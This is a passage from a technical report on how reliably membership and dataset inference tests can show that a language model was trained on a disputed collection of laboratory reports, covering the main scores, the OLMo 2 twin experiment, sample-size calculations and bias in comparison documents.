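Min-K%++ averages the lowest K% of the values in the last column. The word "freezer" is improbable, but its adjusted value is unremarkable because almost any particular noun is improbable after "The". "Sunday" has a much lower adjusted value because the model gave each of the other days of the week a higher probability. The two lowest values, −3.0 and 0.2, average −1.4.

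The reference ratio subtracts the log-likelihood per token under a reference model from that under the tested model:

ratio(d) = L_tested(d) − L_reference(d)

If the reference model gave "Sunday" a probability of 9% instead of 10%, and both models gave the other words the same probabilities, the ratio would be ln(10/9) / 5, or 0.021. One exposure left a trace of about that size in the OLMo 2 experiment.

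LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, uses many reference models. The analyst trains each one on a random half of a pool of documents, so that about half the models have seen any given document. The analyst then fits one normal curve to the document's scores under the models that saw it and another to its scores under the models that did not. If s is the document's score under the tested model, the result is

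Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

Suppose the example sentence has an average score of −2.58 under models that trained on it and −2.60 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups. A score of −2.58 then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If the standard deviation were 0.005, the same score would give a ratio of about 3,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the shift relative to the ordinary variation between models.

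In a treaty dispute, the complainant would need a licence under the treaty to run the full version of LiRA, because it requires training models on the controlled reports. An "offline" version uses only models that were not trained on the document, and measures how unusual the tested model's score would be for such a model. Banaei and colleagues point out that if offline LiRA uses a single reference model and assumes the same variance for every document, it ranks documents exactly as the reference ratio does.

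### Results close to guessing

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five scores on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile's test set was left out of training, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from the same sources. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, AUCs on the whole Pile ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. For computer code, they reached 0.72. Some earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared older documents with newer ones, which a test can tell apart by their dates.

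Duan and colleagues offered two explanations. First, developers train large models on enormous datasets, usually in about one pass, which leaves little trace of any one document. The scores worked better when the researchers tested models that had made several passes through their data. Second, members and non-members share much of their wording. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in unseen biomedical papers from PubMed Central appeared somewhere in the training data. Laboratory reports that describe standard methods in standard phrases would probably have the same problem.

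The reference ratio did best overall, but a good reference model was hard to find because most developers collect their text from the same web, so their datasets overlap. Combining all the reference models the researchers tried did not help much.

### Tests with thousands of reference models

These results could mean that the scores were crude or that single documents leave too little trace to detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanation was right by running LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had attempted with language models. The team trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and used 128 reference models for each test.

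LiRA clearly beat guessing on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size. Its best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC was 0.547 for a model with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. The researchers had expected size to make little difference and could not fully explain the pattern. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much.

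Even the most confident results were often wrong. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members for one model, from a pool in which about half the texts were members. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. They also tried to get the model to reproduce the 713 members, but even the easiest one to reproduce would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

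A complainant could afford to train far fewer reference models than this, if any. With four reference models, LiRA's AUC fell to 0.594 in one comparison, while RMIA, a method designed to need fewer models, reached 0.643.

### OLMo-Detect

Scores that need no reference model are more practical. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 such scores, along with three methods that learn from labelled examples, on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to guess membership from the words alone. Its average AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

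The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest of the 15 scores, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. The best of the methods that learn from examples also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on types of text missing from its training examples. Larger models were slightly easier to test, but this effect nearly levelled off at 13 billion parameters.

The type of text mattered more than the choice of score. Among the methods that worked at all, the average AUC was 0.86 on purpose-built sets of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. On academic papers, probably the closest match to the disputed laboratory reports, it was 0.50. Shi and colleagues checked whether the maths problems were easier to detect because the developer had used them more often, and found that repetition did not explain the difference.

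One score, ReCaLL, gave reversed results on a set of maths problems. ReCaLL compares how well a model predicts a text on its own and after an unrelated passage, on the assumption that the passage disrupts the prediction of members more. On these problems, the passage served as a worked example and helped the model predict the members instead. The AUC was 0.10, which means that the score ranked a non-member above a member nine times out of ten. An expert who had not tested ReCaLL on similar text would have identified the wrong documents as training data.

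### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

None of these studies could measure how much a particular document had changed a full-scale official training run, because none had a copy of the run without it. Banaei and colleagues were able to make this measurement because the Allen Institute publishes the order of OLMo 2 1B's training data. Starting from the institute's checkpoint, they repeated a stage of 23,852 updates, each using 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, but replaced 24,081 chunks, about 0.2% of the total, with chunks containing their own documents. They then used the institute's original run as the copy without those documents.

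Most of the documents were scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers sorted candidates from each source by length and by how well the model already predicted them, and paired neighbours in the sorted list. They then chose one document at random from each of the 7,814 pairs to add to the training data. They also searched all the earlier training data for passages of 40 words or more shared with the documents that were supposed to be new to the model, and removed 156 candidates. Shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain.

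For each document, they measured the gain:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d)

They then subtracted the left-out document's gain from its partner's and averaged the differences over the pairs. The subtraction is essential because the left-out documents also became more predictable, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token, although neither model had trained on them. The new model had learned from similar documents, and small differences in hardware and software between the two runs may also have contributed. After the subtraction, the average effect of a single exposure was the 0.0221 nats per token reported earlier.

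The researchers then tested how well various scores could identify individual members among the 4,832 pairs of new documents used once. Random guessing would catch 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

| What the tester has | Score | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model only | Loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Tested model only | Zlib ratio | 0.517 | 1.2% |
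| Tested model only | Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Tested model only | Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Tested model only | Average of ℓ − μ | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Checkpoint from before the stage | Reference ratio | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Model trained on the official data in another order | Reference ratio | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Exact twin | Reference ratio | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Exact twin | Standardised ratio | 0.778 | 8.8% |

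Without a reference model, a flag would raise the odds that the developer had used a document by a factor of at most 1.6. The zlib ratio did much worse here than on OLMo-Detect, where its AUC for the model of the same size was 0.63. The two experiments used different kinds of text, but unlike Shi and colleagues, Banaei and colleagues also matched their documents for difficulty. Some of the zlib ratio's earlier success may therefore have come from training documents that were easier to predict.

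The choice of reference model made the biggest difference. A model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as useful as the exact twin, so the tester does not need to reproduce the random details of training. However, the reference must be trained on nearly the same data as the respondent's model, and a complainant would not have that data. The best reference available to the complainant might be a checkpoint from just before the disputed training, which in this experiment was little better than no reference.

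### Short posts and long papers

The standardised ratio in the last row of the table allows for noise within each document. For each token, the analyst calculates the difference between its ℓ under the tested model and under the reference. The ordinary ratio is the average of these differences. The standardised version divides that average by its standard error:

standardised ratio = average difference / (s / √T_eff)

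Here s is the standard deviation of the differences within the document, and T_eff is the number of tokens, reduced to account for the correlation between neighbouring tokens. Suppose two documents both have a ratio of 0.03 and an s of 0.3. With 10,000 effective tokens, the standardised ratio is 10. With 100, it is only 1, and a few words could have produced the result by chance. This adjustment more than doubled the share of members detected, but the researchers added it after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation on other models.

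All these figures use one threshold for every type of document. Papers that the model had not trained on scored higher than unseen posts or Wikipedia pages, so they largely determined the threshold that even short posts had to exceed. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type, the ordinary ratio detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of papers. The standardised ratio raised the figure for papers to 12.5%. These rates are less certain than the overall ones because each threshold depended on a few high-scoring unseen documents.

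One exposure had nearly the same average effect on posts (0.0251 nats per token) as on papers (0.0232). The posts were easier to identify because they were short and often formulaic, and their scores varied less. Papers remained harder to identify even when the researchers scored more of each one. The AUC for long papers rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and scoring the rest added almost nothing. By then, most of the remaining variation was between papers, not between words. A complainant with long laboratory reports should therefore expect results closer to those for papers than to those for posts.

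### Why a clear average does not identify one document

A test of a single document is much noisier than a test of thousands of pairs, because averaging over the pairs removes most of the noise, as explained in the first section.

The gains of non-members, the documents left out, averaged 0.0243, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. If these gains followed a normal curve, 1% of non-members would exceed a threshold of about 0.091. A typical member gained 0.0221 more than the non-member average, for a total of about 0.046, or half the threshold. On these assumptions, about 6% of members would exceed it. Only 3.8% did, because the gains did not follow a normal curve and the non-members with the highest gains were mostly papers.

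Much of this variation probably came from the other documents the researchers inserted at the same time, which made some unseen documents much more predictable than others. Between two official runs that used the same data in a different order, the differences on unseen documents had a standard deviation of only 0.0075. If that were the only source of variation, the average effect would be almost three times as large as the noise, and a test could detect most members. But that would require a reference model trained on everything except the disputed document. In the treaty dispute, the developer's published papers would affect some reports more than others, and the complainant could not measure how much.

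### Looking inside the model

Experts who have the full weights can examine more than word probabilities. They can calculate the gradient, which shows how training on the document would change the weights. That change might be smaller if the model had already learned from the document. They can also look at attention, which determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier word when it predicts the next one. Some models have a router that sends each word to a few of many subnetworks, and the routing might differ for familiar text.

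Theorists disagree about how much access to the model's weights could improve the test. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible test depends only on the loss, so the weights would add nothing. Suri, Zhang and Evans replied in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that those assumptions do not hold for the way developers usually train models, and that the best test needs the weights.

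Neither OLMo 2 experiment shows how well scores based on a model's gradients or internal activity would work. Banaei and colleagues did not test such scores, and Shi and colleagues compared only methods that do not read a model's weights or gradients. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that these scores would catch more than 3.8% or 8.8% of members. Before offering one to the panel, the complainant's experts would have to measure its error rates on matched documents, as was done for the simpler scores in the twin experiment.

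## Testing a whole collection

The complainant has accused the developer of training on the collection, so the complainant's experts can combine the scores of many reports into one test, even though each score is almost useless alone.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose a score has an AUC of only 0.55, and the experts pair each disputed report with a similar document that the developer did not use. The report should score higher in about 55% of pairs if the developer trained on the reports, and in about 50% if it did not. With 100 pairs, the report would score higher in about 55 instead of 50, a difference that chance often produces. With 1,000 independent pairs, it would score higher in about 550 instead of 500, and chance would produce at least 550 less than once in 1,000 tries.

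Banaei and colleagues measured this improvement in their experiment on OLMo 2. With the exact twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767 for a single document. It rose to 0.949 when they compared the average score of 10 members with the average of 10 non-members, and to 0.990 with 20 of each. When the reference was instead the checkpoint from before the disputed training, pooling 10 documents gave an AUC of only 0.771, about the same as a single document with the twin.

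### How LLM dataset inference works

Maini and colleagues designed the test that later researchers usually compare their own with. The accuser gives a neutral arbiter the disputed documents and a comparison set, which must come from the same source and which the developer cannot have seen. Their example is an author who published one draft of a chapter and kept the others private. The arbiter randomly divides each set into two parts, A and B.

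Next, the arbiter runs the A parts through the model and calculates 52 scores for each document. These include variants of the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio and the reference ratio. Others compare the document with a copy slightly altered by typos, synonyms or deleted words, on the theory that training helps a model most with the exact wording it was trained on.

The third stage decides how much weight each score deserves. Maini and colleagues found that no score worked on every type of text, and that some did well on one source and worse than guessing on the next. The arbiter therefore fits a linear regression to the A parts, which learns to predict 0 for disputed documents and 1 for comparison documents:

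combined score = w₀ + w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₅₂ × score₅₂

With 52 adjustable weights, a regression can always find some combination that separates two random piles of documents. The arbiter therefore applies the fixed weights to the B parts, which played no role in choosing them, and runs a t-test on the two averages:

t = (comparison average − disputed average) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of documents. Suppose the averages are 0.51 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. With 1,000 documents in each group, t is 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.013. With 100 in each, t is 0.71 and the p-value is about 0.24.

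Because a lucky split could distort the result, Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Their threshold of 0.1 applies to this combined value, so ten p-values must average about 0.01 or less to count as a detection. Ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18, which is above the threshold.

They tried the method on 20 sources in the Pile, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For the largest model, 1,000 training documents and 1,000 held-out documents were enough to detect training on every source, and more than half the sources needed only about 100. Detection was harder with smaller models. The method gave no false positives on unused text, but this check compared two random halves of the held-out text from each source, with only 500 documents in each half. Two random halves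 of one collection match almost perfectly, so the check could not show how often the test would fail with a comparison set that an accuser had put together.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) independently tested a version of the method with four scores instead of 52, using four Pile sources and four Pythia models. This version was right in 28 of 32 cases, and all four errors were failures to detect training on ordinary web pages. The 16 cases with held-out text produced no false positives, but that would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 17% even if the cases were independent, and they were not, because the same text was tested on four models. Across three methods and a wider range of tasks, including some with mismatched comparison documents, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

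### How many documents a test needs

A threshold of 0.1 is too lenient for an accusation between states, so the complainant's experts need to know how much more evidence a stricter one would require. Suppose they have n matched pairs and, for each pair, subtract the comparison document's score from the report's. Let δ be the average difference that training would cause, σ the standard deviation of the differences, and d the ratio δ/σ. The average difference over n pairs has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

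If the developer did not use the reports, the average should be close to zero. The experts report a detection if it exceeds z_α × σ/√n, where z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, the chosen false-positive rate. If the developer did use the reports, the average should be close to δ. To detect this with probability 1 − β, called the power of the test, δ has to be a further z_β standard deviations above the threshold:

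δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ((z_α + z_β) / d)²

For a 5% false-positive rate, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. With the exact twin as the reference, d was 0.71, so n is ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 of their pairs at random, the test detected training in 81% of the draws.

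The last two columns below apply the same formula to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for which z_α is 3.090.

| Reference model | d | Pairs needed at a 5% false-positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.1%, if the developer used a tenth of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.71 | 13 | 31 | About 3,100 |
| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.68 | 14 | 34 | About 3,300 |
| Published checkpoint from before the disputed training | 0.27 | 87 | 212 | About 21,000 |

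(With d rounded to 0.27, the formula gives 85 pairs in the last row; 87 is Banaei and colleagues' own figure.)

Testing at the 0.1% level instead of the 5% level is worth the extra pairs it requires. If the power is 80% in both cases, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 at the 5% level and 800 at the 0.1% level. The first would raise a prior of 10% to 64%, and the second would raise it to 99%. The stricter test takes about two and a half times as many pairs, whereas replacing the twin with the published checkpoint takes nearly seven times as many.

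The checkpoint is a poor reference because the finished model was trained on another 50 billion tokens of other text. Training on that text made some documents much more predictable than others, whether or not the developer had trained on those documents. But the bottom row is the most realistic of the three, since a complainant would lack the data to retrain a closer reference. The complainant would still need the respondent to supply a checkpoint.

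Laboratory reports might also need more pairs than the table gives. For scientific papers alone, d was 0.61 with the exact twin, so the formula gives 17 pairs at the 5% level and 42 at the 0.1% level. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed for small samples, because the experts have to estimate σ from the same few pairs. At the 0.1% level, a t-test would need about 36 pairs where the table gives 31.

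The complainant has 10,000 reports and could easily supply 212, but finding 212 comparison documents that match them would be much harder. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (Ren, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the two sets differ even slightly for reasons other than training, the p-value shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

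### If the developer used only some of the reports

The developer may have collected only the reports available online. If it used a share f of the collection, and the experts sample the reports at random, the average effect falls from δ to f × δ. The noise stays about the same, so the experts need about 1/f² times as many pairs. If the developer used a tenth of the reports, the average effect is a tenth as large and the experts need about a hundred times as many pairs, as the last column of the table shows.

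With the published checkpoint as the reference, the experts would need 21,000 pairs, but the whole collection contains only 10,000 reports. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share they could detect with 80% power if they tested every report:

f = (z_α + z_β) / (d × √n)

At the 0.1% level, this is about 5.5% of the collection (about 550 reports) with the exact twin and about 14.6% (about 1,460 reports) with the checkpoint. These figures also assume 10,000 matching comparison documents, which the complainant is unlikely to have.

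If the complainant knew that 1,000 of the reports had leaked onto a public website, it could narrow its accusation to those. The experts might then need only 212 pairs, provided that the developer had collected nearly all the leaked reports.

Without such knowledge, the experts could divide the collection by origin and test each part separately. Suppose the reports come from ten laboratories, and the developer used all the reports from one and none from the others. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, the experts would run each laboratory's test at 0.01%. With the checkpoint, each test would need about 286 pairs, for a total of 2,860. This is far fewer than 21,000, but the experts would have to announce the division before seeing any scores, and the division would not help if the developer had used a few reports from every laboratory.

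### Tests that need only text output

All these tests require token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Two newer methods use only the text the model generates, but both involve training a model on the disputed documents.

*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CatShift, a test that relies on fine-tuning, a short period of further training that some developers sell as a service. The tester gives the model the first half of each of several documents from the disputed collection and records how it continues them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on other documents from the collection, asks for the same continuations again, and measures how much they have changed. Finally, the tester repeats the process with documents that the developer certainly did not use and compares the two sets of changes.

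The method treats a larger change in the disputed set as a sign of earlier training. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model is more sensitive to adjustments that affect text it already knows, though one might expect a smaller change because the model has less to learn from familiar text. They support their argument with approximations rather than a proof.

In tests on 22 Pile sources with a threshold of 0.1, CatShift wrongly flagged one held-out source for each of two GPT-Neo models and none for the other two models, a total of two false positives in 88 tests. On the smallest Pythia model in the study, it missed 7 of the 22 sources the developer had used, and scientific papers were the hardest to detect. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with a p-value of 0.00006 for a set of books known to be in the training data and 0.71 for a set known not to be. That test covered only one set of each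 kind, so it is weak evidence of the error rate on commercial models.

The second method, from *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the accused model unchanged. The tester takes five openly available models that have not been trained on the disputed dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on that dataset. The tester then looks for questions on which fine-tuning moved all five copies' answers clearly closer to the dataset's. If the accused model answers most of these questions more like the fine-tuned copies than like the originals, the tester concludes that its developer used the dataset.

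Zhou and colleagues identified every model correctly when the innocent ones had been trained on unrelated data. They then made the test harder by training innocent models on one half of a dataset and testing them for use of the other half. For two of the four datasets, the method wrongly flagged 2 and 3 of 20 outside models. Using more varied reference models reduced these errors to 0 and 2. The harder test is closer to the treaty dispute, in which the developer admits training on published papers about the same subjects. But all four datasets consisted of instructions with model answers, which developers use for fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to reports that appeared once in a model's training data among trillions of other tokens.

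The method was also less reliable when the developer had used only part of a dataset. When the developer had used a random 75%, the method missed 1 of 10 models on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed models on all four datasets, including 3 of 10 on each of those two. Zhou and colleagues say that someone who uses only part of a dataset has arguably not used "the dataset". That might be reasonable in a commercial dispute, but partial use would breach a treaty that forbids training on any of the reports.

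Both methods would also create a legal problem for the complainant. CatShift would involve sending hazardous reports to the respondent's computers and would leave the respondent with a model trained on them. Zhou and colleagues' method would produce five such models in the complainant's laboratory. Either test would need a licence under the treaty, and someone would have to make sure the new models were destroyed afterwards.

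### What a positive result means

The null hypothesis of a collection test determines what the complainant can claim after a positive result. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026), the null hypothesis is that the disputed documents' scores follow the same distribution as those of known non-members. Rejecting it shows only that the distributions differ. If the comparison documents match the disputed ones and no other difference explains the result, the panel can conclude that the developer trained on at least some of the collection, but not that it trained on the whole collection or on any particular report.

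Some tests support even weaker conclusions. CoDeC measures whether a model predicts a document better after seeing another document from the same dataset, on the assumption that an example helps less if the model has already trained on that dataset. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried it on the Pile, it flagged all 16 cases of training data but also all 16 cases of held-out text from the same sources, so it was detecting familiarity with a type of text. A developer that had legally trained on thousands of similar papers might well fail such a test.

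The experts would need a separate procedure to name individual documents. Niu and colleagues give each document its own p-value and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to produce a list of suspects. In the OLMo 2 experiment, this approach identified very few scientific papers, even with the exact twin and the standardised ratio. When the expected share of false accusations was limited to 5%, it identified 48 of 1,982 papers if half the candidates were members, and none if 5% or fewer were. The complainant could therefore have overwhelming evidence about the collection but be unable to name a single report that the developer used.

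The average effect also would not show how many reports the developer used. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect on a paper grew almost in proportion to the number of times the model was trained on it, up to 32 times. Training once on all 10,000 reports would therefore produce about the same average as training ten times on 1,000 of them. The spread of the scores might help distinguish these cases, because in the second most reports' scores would be unaffected and the rest would shift a lot. Researchers have started to develop methods for estimating what share of a dataset a developer used, including the one in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026). In this dispute, the share would matter mainly for the remedy.

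## Bias in the comparison documents

A collection test compares the disputed reports with documents that the developer did not use. The complainant has to find these documents after the dispute begins, and every obvious source has a drawback. The developer cannot have used reports that the same laboratories wrote after it finished collecting its data, but those reports describe newer experiments. Older reports from other laboratories have the right dates but follow different templates and cover different organisms. Unpublished drafts match in date and subject but are less polished than the final versions. Any such difference, called a distribution shift, may make the disputed reports easier for a model to predict. The test would then give a positive result even if the developer never used them.

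### Telling the documents apart without the model

If two sets of documents differ in this way, software can often tell them apart without querying the accused model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *SoK* on six datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. In each dataset, the members were texts that a model had probably trained on, and the non-members were later texts from the same source. Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 80% of the documents, using only counts of common words, and tested it on the rest.

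The table compares its results on five of the datasets with the AUCs that the datasets' creators reported for their own membership tests. The membership result for ArXivMIA comes from *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026).

| Dataset | AUC from word counts alone | AUC reported for a membership test | Words that gave the sets away |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages on events) | 0.99 | 0.74 | Years |
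| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | 0.94 | 0.88 | Contractions such as "didn't" |
| Gutenberg (whole books) | At least 0.97 | 0.86 | Standard text added by the website |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.69 | 0.68 | Years in citations |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts of papers) | 0.60 | 0.60 | "Training", "github" |

Word counts matched or beat the membership test on all five datasets. On the sixth, a set of Stack Exchange posts, word counts gave an AUC of 0.61.

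The Gutenberg books show how hard it is to remove such differences. Meeus and the dataset's other creators had made sure that the members and non-members had similar publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it puts at the beginning and end of each book. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC fell only to 0.89. The books added later also contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

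Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found the same problem independently and published *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* within a week of Meeus and colleagues' paper. They call a classifier that has no access to the model a blind baseline, and conclude that the best membership tests may extract no real information about membership. Meeus and colleagues' results on random splits support this conclusion. They ran 11 membership tests on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using six kinds of text that the Pile's creators had divided at random into training and test sets, and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.54.

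If word counts alone give an AUC of 0.99, nobody can tell how much of a membership test's AUC of 0.74 comes from training. This evidence doesn't prove that the earlier tests relied on dates or formatting.

Dataset inference is especially vulnerable to this bias because its regression finds the combination of scores that best separates the disputed documents from the comparison documents. If the newer reports contain more unfamiliar terms, the regression will give more weight to the scores affected by such terms. Checking the result on a separate part of the documents does not help, because both parts contain the same difference.

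Careful filtering can also introduce a bias. The complainant's experts might discard comparison documents that share many phrases with published papers, to be sure that the developer had not effectively trained on them. Duan and colleagues filtered the Pile's test set in this way, removing texts if more than 20% of their seven-word sequences appeared in the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that this raised the blind classifier's AUC on biomedical papers from 0.48 to 0.78, because the papers that remained were no longer typical.

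### Can anyone know the false-positive rate?

Zhang and colleagues argue that better matching cannot solve the problem. Measuring the false-positive rate properly would mean retraining the model many times without the disputed text, which an outsider cannot do. The usual substitute is to run the test on many other documents, but this gives the correct rate only if the disputed text is no different from a random choice among them.

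Later documents fail this condition for the reasons already given. Meeus and colleagues suggest using documents from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data. They tried this with papers from the months on either side of the cutoff for OpenLLaMA, an open model, and the blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.53. Zhang and colleagues object that this method can only test the newest documents, and that a developer's stated cutoff may be wrong. The developer may also have collected the papers a year before its official cutoff, in which case it would have used neither set, and the test would find nothing even if the model had trained on thousands of older papers.

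Drafts raise a different difficulty, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model learns from that too. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter.

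Near-copies can have an even stronger effect. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), a model was trained on close variants of news articles but not on the articles themselves. A membership test wrongly flagged 99.7% of these articles as training data. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia text, the variants raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%. The rates in a treaty dispute would probably be lower, because the news experiment fine-tuned the whole model on data that included the variants, which probably leaves a much stronger trace of them than one pass through trillions of tokens would. But the problem could still arise, since a laboratory report and the journal article based on it may well share whole paragraphs.

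### How far the argument applies to a treaty dispute

Zhang and colleagues' concern about an unlucky training run, described earlier, matters less for a collection of texts than for a single text. Two official runs of OLMo 2 1B that used the same data in a different order differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token on documents that neither had trained on. Training on a document once had an effect about 200 times as large. Random variation in training therefore seems unlikely to shift the average for thousands of reports. However, both runs started from the same checkpoint, so comparing them does not measure how much the earlier training might vary.

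Retraining is also more feasible for a treaty panel than for an author suing a company. The panel could order the respondent to repeat a late stage of training without the reports, on computers that both sides trust. The copy would not have to be exact, since the OLMo 2 run with a different data order was almost as useful as the twin. But that run used the same data, and if the respondent handed over all its data, the panel could search it for the reports and would have little need for the test. Retraining would then mainly be useful for checking whether the respondent had left something out.

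The Harry Potter problem is smaller if the reports never left secure servers, because few other texts would quote or discuss them. But their authors may have published the same findings in journals. If most of the disputed reports led to journal articles and most of the comparison reports did not, a model trained legally on the journals would predict the disputed reports better. The complainant's experts would therefore also have to match the two sets by the share of reports that led to journal articles.

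An uncertain false-positive rate limits how much weight the panel can give to a positive result, but it does not make the test worthless. If the panel thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden bias large enough to produce a positive result, the likelihood ratio is at most 20, as explained earlier. That would raise a prior of 10% to at most 69%, which is enough for the balance of probabilities but below the 75% that judges associate with clear and convincing evidence. Zhang and colleagues are right that the complainant could not present a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ as the chance of a false accusation.

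Some kinds of evidence need no comparison documents, including a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage. One estimate of the false-positive rate is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is tiny if the passage is long and hard to guess, but not if it is a stock phrase. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven models the beginnings of mathematics competition problems that were newer than any of the models. Given the first 80% of the words, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, because many end with a short request such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, they completed none. Laboratory reports also contain many stock phrases, so an expert would have to show that the reproduced passage was not one of them.

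### Papers that the model never saw

Banaei and colleagues knew exactly what they had added in the OLMo 2 experiment, so it shows how much related documents can change the scores. Papers they had not added gained an average of 0.0421 nats per token compared with the twin model, an effect they call spillover. Adding a paper increased its gain by only another 0.0232, so almost two-thirds of an added paper's total gain would have occurred without adding it.

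The shift was much smaller for other kinds of text, at 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for Stack Exchange posts. Papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so the model had learned most about how scientists write. But the amount of inserted text does not fully explain the differences, because edited Wikipedia pages shifted less than new ones even though the researchers had inserted more edited pages.

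The comparison could also be biased against the respondent. If the developer's model was trained on published papers and the complainant's reference model was not, the disputed reports would gain probability relative to the reference model even if the developer had never seen them. Comparison documents from the same field would gain too, so subtracting their gain would remove most of the error. Documents from another field would not gain, so they would not correct it.

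This explains the extreme case mentioned earlier, in which 13 papers that nobody had inserted failed the test in more than 99.9% of trials. The papers had gained about 0.0355 more than the Stack Exchange posts used for comparison, or 1.6 times the average effect of real training.

### Why more documents make it worse

No competent expert would compare scientific papers with forum posts. But a small mismatch can do the same damage if the experts test enough documents. Suppose the disputed reports score higher than their partners by an average of b for reasons other than training, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of σ. Over n pairs, the test statistic for an innocent developer is centred on

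(b / σ) × √n

instead of zero. Adding pairs reduces the noise but leaves b unchanged, just as recording more Soviet explosions could not correct a wrong assumption about the rock. The next table uses the spread from the OLMo 2 experiment, 0.0309, and a bias of 0.00221, one-tenth of the effect of a single exposure.

| Pairs tested | Real false-positive rate of a test designed for 5% | Of a test designed for 0.1% |
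|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 20% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The bias hardly matters with 13 pairs, but with all 10,000 reports it would produce a false positive for almost every innocent developer, with a p-value that looked like overwhelming evidence. A complainant needs thousands of pairs if it has only a weak reference model or if the developer used only some of the reports. In either case, its comparison documents must match the reports nearly perfectly.

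### An audit of 335 results

In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues reported how three methods of testing a collection performed outside the conditions they were designed for. The researchers tested 25 models, including medical and Polish-language ones, mostly on benchmark questions. The methods were right in 201 of the 335 cases where the researchers could check the answer, or 60%. The totals for each method are below.

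| Method | Correct | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Mistook differences between documents for training, and missed training on some small datasets |
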